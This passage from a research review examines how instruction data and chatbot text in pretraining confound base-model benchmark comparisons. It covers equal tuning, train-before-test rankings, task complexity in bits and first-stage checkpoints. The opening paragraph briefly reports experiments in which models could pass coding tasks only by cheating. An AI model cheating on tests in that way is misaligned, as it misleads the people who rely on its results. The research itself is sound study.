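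On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On most tests with realistic chats, the aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version without extra documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three versions were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the topic of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the stories ended.

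The two experiments differ in model size, amount of synthetic text and later training, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together, they suggest that documents about AI reliably change how a model answers questions that resemble those documents. There is much weaker evidence that these documents change how the model behaves when it carries out tasks.

### Which traits changed, and the missing comparison

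Instruction data most reliably improves a base model's ability to solve problems and answer exam questions. A large and varied supply also improves its answers to open-ended requests, and Kodama and Oda's results indicate that tuning doesn't remove all of that advantage. The evidence on refusal and choices in AI dilemmas comes from training on safety texts and stories, not ordinary instruction data. Leaked chatbot text seems most likely to lead an untuned model to greet the user, call itself an AI and stop once it has answered, but none of these studies measures those traits separately.

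The missing comparison needs matched base models with and without instruction data, a tuning set of about a thousand examples, and a test of the answers that the tuned models write. The studies that vary instruction data each lack at least one of these:

| Study | Tuning after pretraining | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | None for the model without instruction data | Benchmarks |
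| Nguyen and colleagues | None | Benchmarks |
| Patel and colleagues | None | Graded answers |
| Kodama and Oda | About a million examples | Graded answers, benchmarks |
| Feng and colleagues | Music texts or FLAN, until the loss stopped improving | Loss |
| Liu and colleagues | LIMA | Loss |

Liu and colleagues come closest to this experiment, since they tuned matched models on LIMA itself and started from web text older than ChatGPT. Testing both models on a few hundred requests would nearly complete it, though a billion-parameter model with 5% FLAN in its pretraining data is a poor proxy for a modern base model. Anyone could also tune Li and colleagues' two released models on LIMA. That would isolate the effect of deliberately added instruction data fairly well, but both models' pretraining data may also include chatbot answers from the web.

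## Two ways to correct the baseline

Doing the missing comparison properly requires pretraining a model twice, which few researchers can afford. Two cheaper methods work with existing models. One is to tune every model on the same task data before comparing them, so that a head start from pretraining no longer matters. The other is to start from a first-stage checkpoint, which some developers save before they add most of their instruction data.

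### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings knowledge of the tests into training. This includes putting instruction data into pretraining and choosing a data mix based on benchmark performance. Unlike test-set contamination, it doesn't require the model to see any test questions. They don't consider it cheating, and compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which helped runners do better and which the organisers allowed everyone to do.

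They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining around then. (Moving the date by two months either way changed little.) To compare the two groups fairly, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\; \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon.$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy and $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The accuracy of random guessing is $r$, which is 25% on MMLU. Models perform at chance until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, and then accuracy rises with slope $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Two models with the same $C$, one from each period, therefore differ in accuracy by $\theta$ on average.

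The team then tuned all 56 models on the same data and refitted the equation. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
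| Older models with and without task tuning | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups after equal tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The older models gained the most from the tuning, with some rising from chance to respectable scores, while the newer ones gained little. This is what one would expect if the newer models had already trained on similar data.

The last two rows report a check without the newer models. The team tuned a copy of each of the larger older models on the task data and compared the copies with the originals. This recreated a gap of about the right size, and tuning both groups again removed it.

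Task practice can therefore produce the gap, but it is harder to establish that it did, because the tuning data may teach more than the form of the test. The 600,000 mathematics problems include MetaMathQA, which extends GSM8K's own training set, and that much practice could make up for a real difference in mathematical ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume practice saturates, meaning that after enough of it, a model's earlier training no longer affects its score. They cite the older models' catching up as evidence of saturation. This is reasonable but a little circular, since the catching up is also what they want to explain.

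The estimates are also less precise than 0.5 suggests. In a related analysis, the estimated remaining advantage of newer models on GSM8K was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a true difference of several points in either direction would fit the data.

### Practice or memorised questions

The evidence for MMLU is stronger because the team could change the form of a test while keeping its questions. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use *completion* scoring, in which the prompt doesn't list the possible answers and the scoring program checks which one the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. An MMLU prompt lists four answers, and the model has to give the letter of one. For a question about which gas plants absorb, completion scoring compares the probabilities of "carbon dioxide" and "oxygen", while the MMLU form compares the probabilities of "A" and "B".

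| Gap between newer and older models | Completion | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Newer models had no clear advantage until the same questions appeared as multiple choice. Scoring MMLU by completion cut the gap between newer and older models from about 7 points to 0.8. A model that had memorised the questions and answers should do well in either format, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models are mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and don't necessarily know more.

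Also scoring the model by completion would have provided strong evidence of whether Ai2's multiple-choice questions from Reddit had taught it facts or only MMLU's format.

The practice that tuning gives seems quite narrow. On five harder benchmarks, the same tuning removed the gap for two and shrank it for three. On MMLU Pro, which offers ten answers per question, the gap only fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points. Most questions in the tuning data had four answers, so the models had practised choosing among A to D, not A to J. With MMLU Pro's questions cut to four answers, the same tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 to 1.6 points, and the remainder was no longer statistically significant.

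The team left out IFEval, the sixth benchmark on the leaderboard these five come from, because it tests instruction following and they were evaluating base models. That is understandable, but their evidence therefore concerns exams and mathematics, and they did not test the assistant behaviour at issue in LIMA.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to a thousand examples

In the notation used earlier, equal tuning found that

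$$A(G+I,\; S_{\text{large}}) \approx A(G,\; S_{\text{large}}).$$

This supports the view that ordinary text supplies most of a model's ability. The Pythia models trained on a dataset from 2020 and did no better than guessing on MMLU. Qwen 1.5, whose developers had put instruction data into pretraining, looked far better. After equal tuning, Pythia, Qwen 1.5 and Llama 2 all followed much the same curve of accuracy against computation, so a tuning set could supply what Pythia was missing.

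But it took 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K, which is 100 and 600 times the size of LIMA's set. The team also measured the older models partway through tuning. On MMLU, the amount of pretraining computation at which models rise above guessing fell as follows:

| Tuning examples | Computation needed (operations) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
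| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

The threshold was still falling between 16,000 and 64,000 examples, so small models were far from saturation at LIMA's size. Large models may need fewer examples. By the same estimate, training LLaMA 65B took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, well above every threshold in the table. Nobody has traced how the gap between newer and older models shrinks as the tuning set grows from zero to a thousand examples, which is the part of the curve LIMA's argument depends on.

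The kind of tuning examples also matters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 36 models that developers had already tuned for instructions or chat. The newer ones still led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, and the lead shrank to 0.1 and 2.7 points only after tuning on the task data. Evidently, ordinary instruction tuning didn't substitute for tuning on the task. Task tuning probably doesn't substitute for instruction data either, given that a million tuning examples didn't make up for missing instruction data in Kodama and Oda's graded conversations. Models with the same exam scores may therefore differ in how good they are as assistants.

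### Measuring potential

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended equal tuning to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 examples from each benchmark's own training set. They measured how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Equal tuning raised the average $\tau$ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%.

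The improvement suggests that uneven practice had been distorting the rankings. Base models that were better at predicting plain text before tuning also tended to do better on the benchmarks afterwards. This again suggests that once practice is equal, benchmark scores mainly reflect general pretraining. Zhang and colleagues call performance after equal practice a model's "potential", and recommend ordinary testing to find out how a model performs as released.

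Equal tuning would also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a benchmark as a game between developers who can each train for the test. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer would gain by changing only their own strategy. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality.

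All this requires a suitable training set, and the choice has a large effect when the set is small. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. The model's accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. So when base models are compared after tuning on a set of LIMA's size, the results partly reflect how well each model suits the chosen examples.

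They propose a way to prepare models without a training set:

1. Apply reinforcement learning with a single question whose answer is known, so that the model learns what kind of output the test requires.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to the benchmark's questions without their answers. The model answers each question several times, and the answers that agree with the majority earn the reward.

Scores then varied by less than a point depending on the choice of the single question. The team trained on test questions, but when it trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

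Before this preparation, published versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training outscored the base model by 27 points on average. Afterwards the difference almost disappeared, although one model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, kept a consistent lead. This agrees with the earlier finding that part of the gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 is recovery. The preparation also corrects the baseline more thoroughly than looking for a better prompt does.

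However, it shows only that the base model already had the ability, not whether that ability came from ordinary text or from the synthetic questions and answers in its pretraining. Majority voting also isn't completely neutral between base models, because it strengthens whatever answer a model gives most often. It helps a model that already answers questions sensibly more than one that mostly continues them with more questions. Wang and Heckel added the first step because voting alone can fail for models that mostly continue the questions.

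### Measuring what is left to add

A researcher can also keep the tuning small and try to remove $I$ by starting from a first-stage checkpoint, instead of making the tuning set so large that $I$ stops mattering. Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from such a checkpoint in most of their experiments and measured the tuning in bits.

They define a task $T$ as a source of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. If the input asks how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, "five" scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. A program's score is its average over all inputs. They define *task complexity*, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, as the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$ when it can use the weights $\theta$ without counting them toward its length. A program that solves 90% of grade-school math problems without a model would need to contain a good deal of English and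 arithmetic, but a program that can use a model may only need to put a few worked examples in front of each problem.

In practice, the length is the size of a Python script plus any examples or extra weights that come with it. Software libraries don't count. The model compresses the examples, so an example $x$ takes about $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$ bits. Suppose a prompt contains two worked examples of 150 tokens each, and the model predicts them well enough that a token takes one bit on average (the numbers are invented). The examples take 300 bits and the team's script for running the prompt takes 3,704, for a total of 4,004. If the model then solves 70% of the problems, $C(T_{70\%} \mid \theta) \le 4{,}004$. This is an upper bound because someone might find a shorter program, and no method can compute the true minimum.

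A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the first-stage Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Most of the program is Python code. Judging by the sizes of the team's scripts, the mathematical examples can account for only about 650 to 1,500 bits. Without such a program, the three first-stage models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

Following instructions took far more bits. The shortest programs found for the best IFEval scores were somewhat more than $10^7$ bits for all three models. That is several times the size of LIMA's entire tuning set, whose 750,000 tokens would come to about 2.3 million bits at an assumed three bits per token. A thousand good examples can make a model a pleasant assistant and still leave it well short of how well it could obey exact constraints.

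Program length does not measure tuning-set size, though, because even a short program can take many training examples to produce. The longest programs in the study contain adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the model. The team trained these on full datasets, including 395,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, but counted only the size of the resulting weights toward program length.

Instruction data in pretraining can also shorten a program in two ways. The model becomes easier to adapt, and the examples take fewer bits to store, because $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$ is the pretraining loss on $x$ measured in bits. The program's length can therefore depend heavily on the choice of checkpoint. If a model trained on fewer worked problems needed three bits per token in the example above, the same prompt would take 900 bits instead of 300.

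### The stage between the two checkpoints

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare models before and after post-training and conclude that post-training "collapses" the complexity of reaching a strong score. Their "pre-trained" model is the last checkpoint from the first stage, and their "post-trained" model is the final Instruct version. Midtraining happens between the two, and although they list its data separately in an appendix, they don't measure a model from the end of midtraining.

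| Tokens in each stage | Olmo 3 7B | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 5.93 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Midtraining, including long documents | 150 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Post-training | 45 billion | 37.5 billion (unique tokens) |

The comparison thus skips more training than it names. With $\theta_1$ for the first-stage checkpoint, $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the released base model and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ for the final one, the measured drop is a product of two:

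$$\frac{C(T_\delta \mid \theta_1)}{C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{post}})} = \frac{C(T_\delta \mid \theta_1)}{C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{base}})} \times \frac{C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{base}})}{C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{post}})}.$$

Only the second factor belongs to post-training. For GSM8K, the first is probably large. The best program of any length brought the first-stage Olmo 3 7B to 67.6%, while *Olmo 3* reports 75.5% for the released 7B base model before any post-training. The two teams may have tested the models differently, but midtraining seems to have made it easy to get a score that no program in the study could get from the earlier checkpoint. This is consistent with one of Ai2's short trial runs, in which a single mathematics dataset from the midtraining mix raised the GSM8K score by 38.2 points over the starting checkpoint.

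The split for IFEval is unknown. The midtraining mix contained over a million assistant conversations, which is reason to suspect that some of the drop happened during midtraining. Ai2 has published the base models, so anyone could take the missing measurement.

None of this affects the 72.2% result, which is more informative because it comes from the first-stage checkpoint. If the team had started from the released base model, the 545 bytes might only have activated what the model had learned in midtraining.

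### How clean a first-stage checkpoint is

A first-stage checkpoint is a clean baseline only to the extent that the developer kept instruction and chat data out of the first stage. The method suits Olmo 3 because Ai2 excluded question-and-answer sets and chats from that stage. It helps little with Instella-MoE, whose main run included data in the style of instruction tuning, or with Poolside's models, whose pretraining mix included instruction-like text.

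Even Olmo 3's first training stage still contains leaked chatbot text, and Ai2's selection of web pages may have increased its share. Ai2's quality filter works like the one in DataComp-LM, but its examples of good text also include two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. Ai2 then repeated the highest-scoring pages within each topic up to seven times. If chatbot transcripts score well on this filter, which is plausible but untested, the model was trained on some of them repeatedly.

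Ai2 also used benchmarks to set the proportions of the first-stage mix. It trained many tiny models, each on a different mix, and measured how well they predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the closest ones. Neither procedure adds instruction data, but both count as training on the test task as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define it. They name Gemma and Llama 3 as models whose developers chose data this way.

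A raw first-stage checkpoint also looks worse than a base model trained to completion on the same kind of text, because the learning rate is still well above zero when the first stage ends. Lowering the rate is enough to improve a model, as it did for OLMo 2. A fairer baseline is a model that finishes its run on web text alone, as in the control arm of Ai2's trial runs.

### Choosing between them

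| Source of practice in answering | Equal tuning | First-stage checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| People's questions and answers | Evens out its effect on the tested task | Leaves it in |
| Leaked chatbot answers | Evens out their effect on the tested task | Leaves them in |
| Web pages rewritten as questions and answers | Evens out their effect on the tested task | Removes only what came after the first stage |
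| Instruction datasets | Evens out their effect on the tested task | Removes only what came after the first stage |

Equal tuning corrects for every source at once and doesn't require anyone to know what the model has read. It does this by masking the difference between models with and without $I$, so it is the right correction for deciding which of two models is better. It is unsuitable for studying where assistant behaviour came from, because that requires measuring the difference it masks. A first-stage checkpoint can still be used to study that question, but it corrects for only part of $I$, and the developer has to have released one.

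A researcher who has neither the training data nor an early checkpoint can still score the same questions by completion and as multiple choice, which takes very little effort. If a newer model beats an older one only on multiple choice, the likely reason is practice with that format. The next step is to tune both models on a public training set. An unusually small gain for the newer model would also suggest practice, provided its score wasn't already near the ceiling. Where no training set exists, majority voting can take its place. For assistant behaviour, the best available check is probably to tune an older model with a dated corpus, such as LLaMA, on the same small tuning set. Such models differ from recent ones in size, data and much else, so a gap between them would be hard to attribute to instruction data alone. But if the older model did just as well, that would be fairly good evidence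 that a small tuning set can work without chatbot text in the pretraining data.
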